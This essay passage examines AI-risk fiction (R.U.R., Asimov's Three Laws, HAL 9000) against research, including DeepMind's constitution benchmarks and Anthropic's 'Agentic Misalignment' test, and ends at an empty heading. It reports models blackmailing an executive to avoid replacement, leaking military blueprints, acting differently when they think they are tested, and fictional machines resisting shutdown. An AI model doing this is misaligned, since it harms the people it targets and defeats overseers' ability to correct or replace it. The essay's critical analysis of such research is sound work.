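For the engineers, a friendly robot does what it is told and wants nothing in return. Rubin suggests that this is why they left out pain, since a worker who feels none will work harder and longer. The robots then damage themselves, and he thinks exhaustion could cause the fits in which they gnash their teeth and stop working. The play doesn't confirm this, but it is a reasonable guess, since the robots can't feel when to stop.

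Domin judges the robots by the abundance they will bring, which is supposed to turn all humanity into an aristocracy. He admits that "some awful things may happen" on the way, and when they do, he regrets only that people didn't have another hundred years to make the change. Busman, the bookkeeper, also once had a beautiful ideal of a new world economy. By the time the robots surround the house, he has decided that the world runs on "the petty wants of all respectable, moderately thievish and selfish people", and that the robots' job is to satisfy those wants at a profit.

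Helena asked Gall to alter some of the robots because she wants robots and humans to treat each other as equals. Rubin points out that she had once joked about coming to the island to stir up a revolt. The last idea is love, which arises unplanned between two robots when all but one of the humans are dead. One of the two is the robot Helena, whom Gall had built and written off as "good for nothing".

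Calling all of these "ideas of friendliness" is a stretch. Profit is a reason for selling robots whatever they are like, and the love at the end is between robots and does nothing for the human race. The list supports the narrower point that everyone on the island has a clear idea of what robots are for, but nobody has to decide what happens when those purposes conflict. A robot that obeys its buyer will fight for a buyer who wants a war, which is bad for Domin's paradise, and a robot that considers itself anyone's equal may stop obeying. A design team could solve its technical problem perfectly and still leave these conflicts to the customers.

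Rubin cares most about what happens to the people. He asks whether any good can come of making robots more responsible so that humans can be less so. Domin sets out to change the human condition by relieving everybody else of responsibility. By the time disaster comes, the managers are avoiding responsibility too, and they argue Gall out of his confession. Rubin sees the same wish in anyone who wants a machine to take over hard decisions. He recalls Adam Smith's story of a boy who worked a valve on an early steam engine and found a way to make it work by itself. Rubin thinks each job we escape makes it easier to imagine escaping another, until it is hard to say what humans are for.

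### Whether Rubin is fair to his targets

Yudkowsky cares a great deal about an AI's motives, although Rubin takes him to care only about how it behaves. Rubin's reading has some basis, because Yudkowsky defines friendliness by behaviour that people would call friendly, and he doesn't want to copy human friendship instincts into a machine. But Yudkowsky also insists that the AI must want to be friendly, even if its motives don't have to work as ours do. He says that he is an altruist because he wants to be one, and he hopes to transfer that to the AI.

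Rubin also objects that an AI which learned morality from its programmers would inherit their confusion. Yudkowsky had answered this in 2001. He writes that the programmers' morality should carry no more weight with a grown-up AI than anyone else's, and that a truly perfect AI would act well even if all its programmers were mistaken. Rubin leaves this out. He could have replied that such a requirement is much easier to state than to meet, and in 2001 nobody had a machine to try it on.

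Rubin's best objection survives these corrections. If a machine had better moral judgement than ours, some of its right decisions would look wrong to us, and so would its mistakes. It could show us its reasoning, but Rubin asks how many lifetimes a person would need to work through it. We would have to take the machine's goodness on faith, which he finds ironic in people who don't believe in God. Yudkowsky answers that people share enough moral judgement to give the designers a target, since at least 95% of them would agree that an AI should not wipe out humanity. That deals with the extreme case, but it doesn't help the family who cannot tell whether the machine was wise or mistaken to refuse their relative an operation.

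Rubin's argument is weaker when he calls the moral machine a "safe slave". Yudkowsky says a Friendly AI is not a tool and would refuse its programmers anything it would refuse a stranger. This undermines the comparison with slavery but makes the dependence worse, because people would be relying on something they neither commanded nor fully understood.

Rubin is less fair to Wallach and Allen. He describes writers on machine morality as focused on "the glories of an AI-powered, post-human future", but these two worry about credit cards and driverless trains, and they say outright in their 2006 article that they are not futurists. A few months after Rubin's essay appeared, Allen wrote in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011) that he was sceptical of the Singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence surpasses ours, and that "friendly A.I." would need considerable scientific progress.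 Rubin does have some reason to group them with Yudkowsky, because Wallach lists "friendly AI" among the names for his own field.

Rubin also says that these writers all but ignore what moral machines would do to human beings. He exaggerates, but he is right that they spend very little time on what he considers the main issue. Allen and colleagues devote one sentence to whether the technology might undermine beliefs about human moral responsibility that hold society together. They also want less "false reliance" on automation and more human intervention if engineers cannot build reliable moral machines. Elsewhere they simply state that relying on such systems won't undermine our basic humanity.

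The critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar complaint from engineering, that Wallach and Allen treat independence from direct human oversight as crucial and so pay too little attention to machines that don't need to be independent. A lift never has to choose whom to hit, because its shaft keeps people out of the way, and a surgeon directly controls a surgical robot. Rubin neglects these options as well. A hospital can buy the robot and keep the surgeon responsible, without giving up anything Alquist would mind losing.

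### Superfluous people without a massacre

Most of Rubin's argument holds even without the massacre in *R.U.R.* The robots still do all the work and fill the armies, and humanity is still dying out because births have stopped. Rubin's remark that the revolt only made the real hierarchy obvious does not depend on the killing.

Without the killing, however, Rubin has to explain why dependence is bad. A city depends on its waterworks, but nobody thinks the waterworks rule it. Rubin acknowledges this, saying that the power station doesn't decide how much electricity he should use and that his car is "not yet" making his travel decisions. He thinks machines that decide for themselves change the relationship. Perhaps they do, but they might still decide in our favour. In the play, dependence becomes harmful because the robots revolt. Without the revolt, Rubin has only the failure of births, for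 which Čapek gives no believable biological cause, and the old argument that owning slaves is bad for the owner's character. That argument may be correct, but the events of a play can't show that it is.

He admits that handing over responsibility needn't end as it does in *R.U.R.*, and that such an ending may not even be the most likely one. But he forgets this when he warns that Yudkowsky, Wallach and Allen may be preparing the kind of dehumanizing results that Čapek "made plain for us almost a century ago". Čapek invented those results, so treating them as discoveries is generalizing from fictional evidence.

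Jan Kulveit and colleagues offer a better account of the missing step in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because these systems have always depended on people. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so ordinary people have some bargaining power even when their votes count for little. If AI comes to do this work better and more cheaply, the systems can run without most of us and have less reason to respond to what we want. Competition makes it hard to hold back from using AI, as it does for the robots' buyers in *R.U.R.* Losses in one area also cause losses in another. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits to influence the government that might have protected them. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose control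 of its future in this way, even if no AI plotted to take it.

Čapek's second act contains a good deal of this, but it differs in how being superfluous harms people. Alquist blames the lack of children on what idleness has done to men. Rubin is gentler, but he too fears for what people become when they give up work and responsibility. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could stay sober and hard-working and still lose their influence just as completely if nothing important depended on their work. Alquist's habit of laying bricks would not win any of it back.

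Their account also casts doubt on Domin's assumption, which nobody in the play questions, that everyone will have goods once they cost almost nothing. Somebody will still own the factories, and people without wages or bargaining power would have to rely on the generosity of the owners or the state.

This outcome would make a poor film because it has no villain and no siege. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that we may underrate it for that reason, but it still needs evidence and is open to dispute. People who own shares, vote and have AI systems working for them might use all three to protect their position. Laws can also keep people in jobs that machines would do more cheaply, as long as those who benefit have enough influence to preserve the laws. Governments that live on oil revenue are an imperfect comparison, but they too can pay their bills without much help from their citizens. Many of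 them spend generously but ignore complaints. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

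## Asimov's robot stories and the Three Laws

Isaac Asimov, an American science fiction writer who also became a professor of biochemistry, objected to AI catastrophe stories about sixty years before Yudkowsky did, and he responded by writing a different kind of robot story. He began reading science fiction in the 1930s and soon got bored with its robots. In an introduction that the University of Michigan reproduces, he blames the influence of "Frankenstein and Rossum" for a stock plot in which people create robots that destroy them. He calls it a "dull hundred-times-told tale" and says he resented its "purely faustian interpretation of science", in which whoever seeks dangerous knowledge is punished for it.

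### The Frankenstein complex

Asimov called the attitude behind such stories the Frankenstein complex, which he defined as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". His main argument against it, quoted by Aberystwyth University, was that robots are manufactured products, so their makers would think about how they could hurt somebody and build in safeguards. People already do this when they put hilts on knives, banisters on stairs and safety valves on pressure cookers.

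This complaint is better than most complaints about "Hollywood" because it concerns how the catastrophe happens, which anyone can compare with how engineers behave. Engineers do fit safeguards, though often late and not always well enough. Steam engines, which EBSCO lists among Asimov's examples, support his argument poorly, since boilers kept exploding and killing people long after the invention of the safety valve.

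He is also a little unfair to the two stories he names. In Mary Shelley's novel, as Aberystwyth University points out, the creature turns violent only after its maker abandons it. The company in *R.U.R.* has safeguards of a sort, but its staff undermine them and its customers arm the robots.

From 1939 Asimov wrote stories in which robots were "the servants, friends and allies of humanity". According to Robohub's *The original “I, Robot” had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), his predecessor Eando Binder began a series about a robot named Adam Link in 1939 with "I, Robot", a title that Asimov's publisher later reused against Asimov's wishes. Asimov contributed the built-in safeguard. EBSCO credits the editor John W. Campbell with deriving the Three Laws of Robotics from Asimov's stories, and a character first recites them in "Runaround" (1942).

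Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being" or, "through inaction", let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Asimov was relieved to find that the laws, sixty-one words by his count, were ambiguous enough to keep supplying him with plots.

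### A robot that runs in circles

"Runaround" takes place on Mercury in 2015. Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan have come to see whether an abandoned mine can be reopened, and they need selenium to repair the photocells that protect their station from the sun. Donovan sends a new robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away, but five hours later Speedy hasn't returned. His signal shows that he is circling the pool. When the men get close, he recites Gilbert and Sullivan at them and runs off.

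Powell works out what has happened. Speedy was so expensive that his makers strengthened the Third Law in him, which makes him unusually wary of damage. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law acts on Speedy only weakly. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which attacks iron, and Speedy is mostly iron.

In Asimov's robots, the laws act as competing pressures. Speedy's order is equally strong wherever he stands, but self-preservation grows stronger as he nears the pool and the gas gets thicker. He advances when he is far away and the order is stronger, and retreats when he gets close and self-preservation is stronger. At the distance where the two are equal he can do neither, so he runs around the pool in a rough circle.

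The men first try to drive Speedy away from the pool by throwing jars of oxalic acid behind him, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. This raises *D*, but it only moves the point of balance, and Speedy returns when the gas clears. Powell then uses the First Law by walking out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for only about twenty minutes and calling for help. Speedy recovers and carries him into the shade. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and Speedy returns in forty-two minutes.

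Nobody in the story is malicious. A manufacturer changed a safety setting to protect a valuable product, and a user gave a vague order at a site with a hazard he didn't know about. Two men will die without the selenium, but the First Law has no effect for hours, apparently because nobody told Speedy what the selenium was for.

Asimov also departs from his own wording. As written, the Third Law gives way to the Second whenever they conflict, so Speedy should walk into the gas however casually Donovan spoke. He doesn't, because his brain weighs the laws against each other instead of following their written ranking. Similarly, a real machine may follow a slightly different version of the rules people write for it, even if the written rules are perfectly clear.

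### Objections to the laws as a design

The First Law doesn't define "harm", and Asimov built the plot of "Little Lost Robot" on that omission. In the story, physicists have to spend short periods in gamma radiation too weak to hurt them. The robots keep rushing in to drag them out, arguing that a man might forget the time and stay too long. The government then secretly orders robots without the clause about inaction, because the standard robots keep interrupting the work.

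*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite failure, in which a robot refuses to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. Changing the law to "minimize harm" solves that problem, but the robot then has to compare harms, and it may decide to hurt one person for the sake of several. When the researchers had a language model check instructions over live video, it objected to cutting a banana, which it classified as fragile, and an egg, which it classified as a living thing. The objection about the banana is silly, but people disagree about the one about the egg.

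A robot must also know that harm will follow. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot told to deliver a cake when the package is really a bomb. If the robot has no trustworthy information about the package, no rule can help it.

Ranking the laws settles conflicts between them, at least in theory, but not conflicts within the First Law. If two people are drowning and a robot can reach only one, it lets someone come to harm whatever it does.

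The Second Law requires robots to obey human beings but doesn't specify which ones, so a burglar's orders count too. Robots that run on language models have a related weakness. Sermanet and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which attackers used carefully worded prompts to get such models to take dangerous actions, and succeeded every time.

Philosophers also worry about what the Second Law does to the robot. *Robots, Slaves in Isaac Asimov's Robot Stories* contrasts ordinary machines, which just carry out commands, with Asimov's robots, which are social beings and so can be judged ethically for their behaviour. If that is right, the laws look like slavery. Any passer-by can order a robot to destroy itself, and it has to obey unless this would endanger a human. In "Runaround" the older robots address Powell as "Master", and he explains that their makers gave them "slave complexes"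 to calm public fears. Speedy, another robot in the story, is confused, apologetic and afraid of a scolding, so it is hard to defend the Second Law by saying that robots have no feelings and lose nothing by obeying.

In "Little Lost Robot", Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in many of the stories, says that all normal life resents domination, and that without the First Law a robot would kill the first person who tried to give it an order. Asimov had mocked other writers for their murderous robots, but by Calvin's account his own would be just as murderous without the First Law. Yudkowsky's argument about evolution counts against both kinds of robot.

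### Whether reassuring stories mislead

Asimov said that people might know about the laws intellectually and still feel "an ineradicable fear and distrust" of robots, according to Giant Freakin Robot's *Isaac Asimov’s Robot Visions Is Truly Visionary*. *Artificial instinct (2021)*, an article about the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, complains that serious scholarship in AI ethics sometimes quotes the laws "as if they were genuine proposals". It recommends Lem's robot stories instead, because they concentrate on human and social failures.

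Anyone who expects engineers simply to build in the Three Laws is generalizing from fictional evidence, which is as much a mistake when the story is comforting as when it is frightening.

The most misleading thing in Asimov's stories is probably that the laws are almost impossible to remove. In "Little Lost Robot" a mathematician explains that a robot brain without the First Law would be completely unstable, because its equations would have no real solutions. This lets Asimov skip the problem of getting a machine to follow rules and explore what happens when the rules are imperfect. Developers of language models have no such equations and cannot guarantee that a model will follow a given rule in every situation.

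The plots are also reassuring because someone usually works out what is wrong with the robot. Powell diagnoses Speedy in a few hours, and Calvin usually finds the answer by the last page. A magazine would have been unlikely to publish a story in which the robot's fault stayed a mystery, so Bostrom's good-story bias may apply to Asimov's puzzles as well as to robot wars.

His reassurance becomes strange in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950). Computers called the Machines manage the world's economy. They have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and they conclude that economic disruption harms humanity most. Losing the Machines would cause the worst disruption, and Calvin explains, "Their first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us." They arrange for their opponents to lose important posts, and won't explain why because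 the truth might hurt human pride. The head of the world government calls this horrible, but Calvin replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!"

"The Evitable Conflict" is an AI catastrophe story because the Machines rule humanity, although Susan Calvin, Asimov's best-known robot expert, approves of the outcome. The story contains an early version of the argument that an agent with almost any goal has reason to avoid being shut down. The Machines take control by interpreting the First Law broadly, without anyone disobeying the Laws or building a faulty machine. Readers who remember only that Asimov's robots are safe have missed that the people in this story lose control of their future.

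### Testing the laws on language models

For decades engineers had a simpler reason not to use the laws. Sermanet and colleagues quote roboticists' answer from 2009: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A language model can read English, so a developer can now put the laws, or any other rules, in front of each request. In March 2025 two Google DeepMind studies measured the effect. Both call such rules a constitution, the word Anthropic also uses for the document it trains its Claude models on.

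The larger study introduced the ASIMOV Benchmark. Some of its scenes began as ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator added it. The benchmark also includes short scenes based on American hospital reports of injuries, and invented dilemmas. The model being tested reads a scene and an instruction, such as leaving a kitchen with the stove on, and judges whether the instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The score is the share of judgements that match human votes, and guessing gets about 50%.

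They compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. They also ran an "adversary" version, in which they prompted the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution.

The other study, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), used a language model to recall moments in 824 works when an AI or robot made a decision. Most of the works were fiction, but 95 were scientific books. The model described each situation and generated alternative decisions, which produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers. The scored test has only 51 questions, drawn from six works: *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *2001*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and Bostrom's non-fiction book *Superintelligence*. Three people voted on the answers, and the main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

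| Constitution given to the model | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, adversary | SciFi, normal | SciFi, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, after one automatic amendment | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 rules generated from science fiction, after ten rounds of amendment | 85.8% | 81.4% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

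On the ASIMOV Benchmark, the Three Laws added only 1.5 percentage points to the score in normal use. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, slightly more than the sixty-one-word Three Laws, which suggests that most of the performance came from what the model had already learned. The laws helped much more against the adversary prompt. Part of that gain probably comes from the question the model was asked, since checking an instruction against a text is easier than deciding whether the instruction is desirable.

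Long constitutions resisted the adversary prompt best. The constitution with the highest average score on the ASIMOV Benchmark, 84.3%, was about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. Automatic amendments meant to close loopholes often made the Three Laws worse. They worked better on a rule the model had derived from *R.U.R.*, which allowed a robot to attack humans in "immediate self-defense". The amended rule forbade self-defence that put a human at any risk, roughly matching Asimov's ranking of the First Law above the Third.

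### What the 95.8% and the 21.2% measure

With one amendment, the Three Laws got the top score on SciFi-Benchmark, a test by Sermanet and colleagues. They agreed with the voters on 181 of the 189 answers, or 95.8%, compared with 172 for Asimov's original wording. The decisions that machines made in the original stories scored 21.2%. But the researchers tried 182 constitutions on the same answers, so the best one will look somewhat better than it is.

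A model also produced the scenes from memory, without being given the books or films. In the question based on *The Terminator*, the military computer Skynet plans a nuclear strike to protect the planet, but in the film it sees humans as a threat to itself. The researchers argue, fairly, that an inaccurate scene can still pose a good dilemma. A more serious problem is that the model may have recognised famous plots whose morals appeared many times in its training data. Keeping only unanimous votes also removed many of the harder cases.

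The 21.2% is the share of fictional decisions that the voters approved of, while the 95.8% is how often a model correctly labelled possible decisions as good or bad. A model can get a question right by labelling a nuclear launch undesirable, but it never has a missile to launch or a task that launching one would help it finish. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the model would behave well if it had both.

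The figure for fiction is low partly because stories need machines to make bad decisions. Picking at random would match the voters about half the time, so the machines in these works choose far worse than chance. If the computer in *2001* opened the door when the astronaut asked, the film would lose one of its most famous scenes. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge this pressure to entertain, and their result roughly measures the selection behind Bostrom's good-story bias, though only in six works, one of which isn't fiction. The result is a reason not to estimate how often real machines make bad decisions from how often machines in films do. The real frequency could still be high or low.

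The researchers had a model label the reasons for bad decisions in 783 works. Misinterpreted instructions were the most common, at 14.8%, compared with 5.1% for self-preservation and 0.5% for lack of empathy. They go further and argue that this favourite plot is unrealistic, because current models seem to understand what people mean. They also doubt Bostrom's example of a machine that is told to make paperclips and converts the whole world, including us, into paperclips. In their tests, the model kept choosing to make a reasonable number, even when they told it that human survival depended on making more.

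That is good evidence against the idea that a machine would be too stupid to see what its owner wanted. Bostrom's underlying claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A machine could therefore understand its owner perfectly and still pursue a different goal. Labelling answers tests whether a model understands what people want, but to learn what it will do, researchers have to give it a goal, tools and an opportunity to misuse them, and watch.

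## HAL 9000 and tests in which models face replacement

An early draft of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) had a robot named Socrates who obeyed Asimov's laws. When his designer asked him to turn off the oxygen to two people in hibernation, Socrates refused and cited the First Law. The film's co-writers, director Stanley Kubrick and novelist Arthur C. Clarke, eventually replaced him with HAL 9000, a computer that runs a spaceship and turns off the life support of three hibernating astronauts. HAL has a goal, the means to do harm and a reason to use them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put real language models in a similar position in a fictional office.

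### What HAL does, and why

HAL controls Discovery One on its voyage to Jupiter. Astronauts Frank Poole and Dave Bowman are awake, and three colleagues are in hibernation. HAL reports that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail, but Poole and Bowman can find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a pod, where HAL can't hear them, to discuss disconnecting him, but he reads their lips through the window. When Poole goes outside to put the part back, HAL uses a pod to kill him, and while Bowman is out trying to rescue Poole, HAL cuts off the sleepers' life support.

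HAL then refuses to let Bowman back in, explaining that the mission is "too important" to be put at risk by the crew's plan to disconnect him. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and pulls out HAL's modules one at a time. HAL's mind fails gradually, and by the end he is singing "Daisy Bell".

The film leaves HAL's motives ambiguous, but Clarke's novel of the same year explains them. The planners told HAL and the three hibernating astronauts the mission's real purpose but, according to SparkNotes' chapter summary, thought it best not to tell Bowman and Poole. HAL, who was built to report information accurately, therefore has to deceive the two people he works with every day. LitCharts' *2001* describes a conflict between "truth and the concealment of truth" that wears him down until he makes mistakes. He might have coped with that, but the mistakes lead people to plan to disconnect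 him, which he regards as death.

In Clarke's sequel *2010* (1982), HAL's designer works out that HAL turned to murder to obey two conflicting instructions. With the crew dead, he could keep the secret without lying to anyone.

A real system could plausibly fail this way. Each instruction was reasonable on its own, and apparently nobody asked what the computer would do when it had to follow both. Asimov's robot Speedy was also caught between two rules, but he could only run in circles, while HAL could end the conflict by killing the people who caused it.

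HAL's fear of death is harder to accept as engineering, because contradictory orders don't make a computer afraid of dying. But he has a reason to resist disconnection even without that fear, since a disconnected computer can't complete its mission. He gives Bowman this reason at the airlock. Asimov's Machines similarly protected themselves for humanity's sake.

Kubrick gave a different explanation in a 1969 interview, quoted in The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?*. He said HAL had an emotional crisis "because he could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". That is closer to wounded pride than to a badly written specification. Viewers can only argue about which account fits the film better, because HAL has no workings to check beyond what the two men wrote.

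### The scientists Kubrick consulted

People sometimes defend the realism of *2001* by pointing to its scientific advisers, who included Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. In interviews filmed by Web of Stories in 2011, Minsky said that Kubrick first came to ask him about computer graphics, hoping to use them for much of the film. Kubrick decided that animators were better, and artists drew the flickering displays by hand.

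Kubrick also asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected their voices to be very good by then, but doubted that they would understand much of what they said. He later thought he had been right.

These conversations had little influence on HAL's character. Kubrick wouldn't reveal the plot, and Minsky told Web of Stories that he "didn't know much about HAL" except that the film would have an intelligent machine. On hardware, he advised that such a computer would consist of many black boxes, according to Museum of the Moving Image's *Marvin Minsky and HAL 9000*. He also sketched the mechanical hands of the ship's pods, on the back of an envelope as he remembered it, and Kubrick built them exactly as drawn. The whole thing took about three days, he told Web of Stories.

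The other adviser was I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War. His contribution is even less clear. The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, suggests that he "must have seemed the obvious man" to ask because he had published two works on intelligent machines in 1965, but it records no advice that he gave. Virginia Tech Special Collections, which holds his papers, appears to be guessing when it writes that HAL "presumably owed much" to him. The Independent adds that Good mostly thought of computers as a marvellous tool but occasionally suspected they might become dangerous.

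So the film's advisers are a poor reason to trust it as a forecast. The scriptwriters came up with the murders. Minsky helped with the look of the machinery, and his one recorded prediction about a talking computer was that, unlike HAL, it wouldn't understand much.

### Scientists who took a hypothesis from fiction

Fiction also influenced scientists. In a 1951 lecture, Turing considered what would follow if people built machines that could think. He expected them to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, since they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage we should expect them to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

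Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) is about a country that has destroyed most of its machines. The narrator reads the treatise that persuaded people to do this. According to the treatise, machines were developing much faster than animals ever had, and people already spent their lives tending them. Butler was applying Darwin's theory of evolution to steam engines, and readers have never been sure how serious he was.

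Good went further in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than we can, and these could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" (reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*).

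Neither Turing nor Good was generalizing from fictional evidence. Turing named a novel to identify an outcome, but his reasons for expecting it were about machines. Good's argument doesn't depend on stories about robots, and one can object to it without mentioning them. For example, each improvement might be harder to find than the last, which would slow the explosion to a stop. Fiction had only kept the idea in circulation while most scientists ignored it.

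Turing and Good could not test whether a machine would try to avoid being switched off, because they had no machine that could plan a way to do it.

### Anthropic's blackmail test

Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, in June 2025. The title refers to misaligned action by a model that is using tools to carry out a task. The paper tested whether a model with an ordinary business goal would act against the company using it if that was the only way to avoid being replaced or to achieve its goal.

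Anthropic's researchers invented a company called Summit Bridge and told each model that it was Alex, an AI that handled the company's email. The model controlled an email account, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025). Its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests.

The model could learn from the company's messages that management now wanted a more international strategy. An executive named Kyle Johnson planned to shut Alex down at 5 p.m. that day and replace it with a system that supported the new strategy. Other messages revealed that Kyle was having an extramarital affair. No one told the model to use this information. It could write to Kyle, write to someone else, or do nothing and let the replacement go ahead.

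In an early demonstration, a Claude model wrote to Kyle and threatened to send details of the affair to the board and others. "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential," it wrote.

The researchers then ran a text version of the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did so in the original scenario, but did in 12% of runs of an adapted version. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the original scenario. In a version adapted for them, their rates were 9% and 1%.

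These runs combined two pressures, the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's. The researchers also tried them separately:

- With the threat but no conflict of goals, some models still blackmailed Kyle, so a model didn't need to be defending its assigned goal.
- With the conflict but no threat, the researchers used a different temptation. The model worked for a defence contractor, and an outsider who claimed to share its goal asked for secret military blueprints. Models from every developer leaked them at least some of the time.
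- With neither pressure, the messages still revealed the affair, but blackmail all but disappeared.

The last result matters most for interpreting the others. What the models did with the information depended on whether they had something to gain from it, so they were not simply repeating any scandal they came across.

In a further experiment, the researchers added direct orders, including one not to use people's personal affairs as leverage. This reduced the blackmail considerably but did not stop it. In another, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested.

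Other researchers have also reported models that interfered with attempts to shut them down.

### Is the test a piece of science fiction?

Summit Bridge and Kyle are fictional. The scenario resembles a thriller, with a secret, a villain of sorts and a five o'clock deadline, so it is easy to guess what comes next. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make the best case that such tests show less than they seem to. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that itself tests models for dangerous behaviour, and they say they want better research because they take the risks seriously.

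They draw a comparison with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Researchers and journalists were enchanted. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky, reviewed many hours of video and found that the humans had unconsciously prompted Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange.

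Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in research on scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They criticize its reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories, and language that credits models with human intentions. One of their examples is Harari's story about GPT-4 hiring a human. A researcher had suggested the hiring website and, because the model couldn't browse the web, did the browsing for it.

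They also think a menacing cover story can make ordinary behaviour look frightening. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver between them without alarming anyone. When the contradictory instructions are about being switched off, people treat the same wavering as evidence of an existential threat.

Summerfield and colleagues point out that the researchers who ran the blackmail test acknowledge in their supplementary material that they closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The result shows that models can produce such behaviour, but it is little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived situation. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor who may play a gangster and shoot his rivals on stage every night, which tells us nothing about what he believes or how he behaves at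 home.

Amanda Gefter takes a similar view in an April 2026 essay for Quanta Magazine. According to its summary, our stories about AI acquiring a will to survive and manipulating people "say more about us than they do about language models".

Some of these complaints don't apply to the blackmail test. The researchers ran the scene 100 times on each model, so the result isn't an anecdote. They also used controls, which made a large difference. The dessert example doesn't fit either, since no instruction told the models to blackmail Kyle. They had to come up with it, or at least infer from the messages that it was possible.

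The complaint about contrivance is fair. Lynch and colleagues concede that placing so much important information close together may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect. The playwright Anton Chekhov advised that a gun on the wall in the first act should go off later. A model trained on millions of stories might likewise treat an affair mentioned in an inbox as a detail that should be used.

This is a good reason not to treat the 96% as a measure of how dangerous Claude Opus 4 was in an office. The sampling error over 100 runs is only about four percentage points either way, but all the runs used one inbox, which the researchers designed to bring out the behaviour, and a different inbox might have produced 2%.

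The objection is weaker than it appears, because real work also contains material for plots. Companies do replace software, executives have affairs, and people discuss both by email. A criminal could also send an agent messages designed to create such a situation. Even very unlikely situations occur if there are enough chances. Suppose that one task in a million gave an agent both a threat and a secret, and that the agent attempted blackmail in 1% of those cases. That would be one attempt per hundred million tasks, or ten a day if agents carried out a billion tasks daily. These numbers are invented, but they show why it can be worth testing a rare situation.

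The comparison with an actor is also incomplete. An actor playing a gangster has a prop gun and knows that the other actor will get up again, but a model connected to an email account may have no reliable way to tell a test from a real office. In a real office, the executive would receive the threat even if the model sent it while playing a character called Alex.

Claude resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it stated that Kyle was real and 6.5% of the time when it stated that the situation was a test. This counts against the simplest version of the staging objection, that the models resorted to blackmail because they recognised a piece of fiction. If that were the reason, one would expect more blackmail when Claude stated that it was in a test. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't assign those beliefs at random, and what a model writes about its situation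 may not be what drives its behaviour. Claude may also have learned to behave well in tests. The higher rate when Claude stated that Kyle was real is no more reassuring under any of these possibilities.

Anthropic has since accepted much of the critics' explanation but not their conclusion. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in such stories. They still consider the test representative of a much broader failure in Claude's alignment, and they have since retrained newer models to correct it. If they are right, the model was both acting out a story and misbehaving.

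Calling the test science fiction also overlooks that the researchers did not decide how it would end. Lynch and colleagues invented the company, the affair and the deadline, just as Clarke invented HAL's secret orders, but Clarke also decided how HAL would respond. In the test, the responses came from the models, and o4-mini usually responded differently from Gemini. The researchers could also remove the threat or the conflict and run the test again, whereas Clarke would have had to write the new outcome himself.

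### HAL and the models compared

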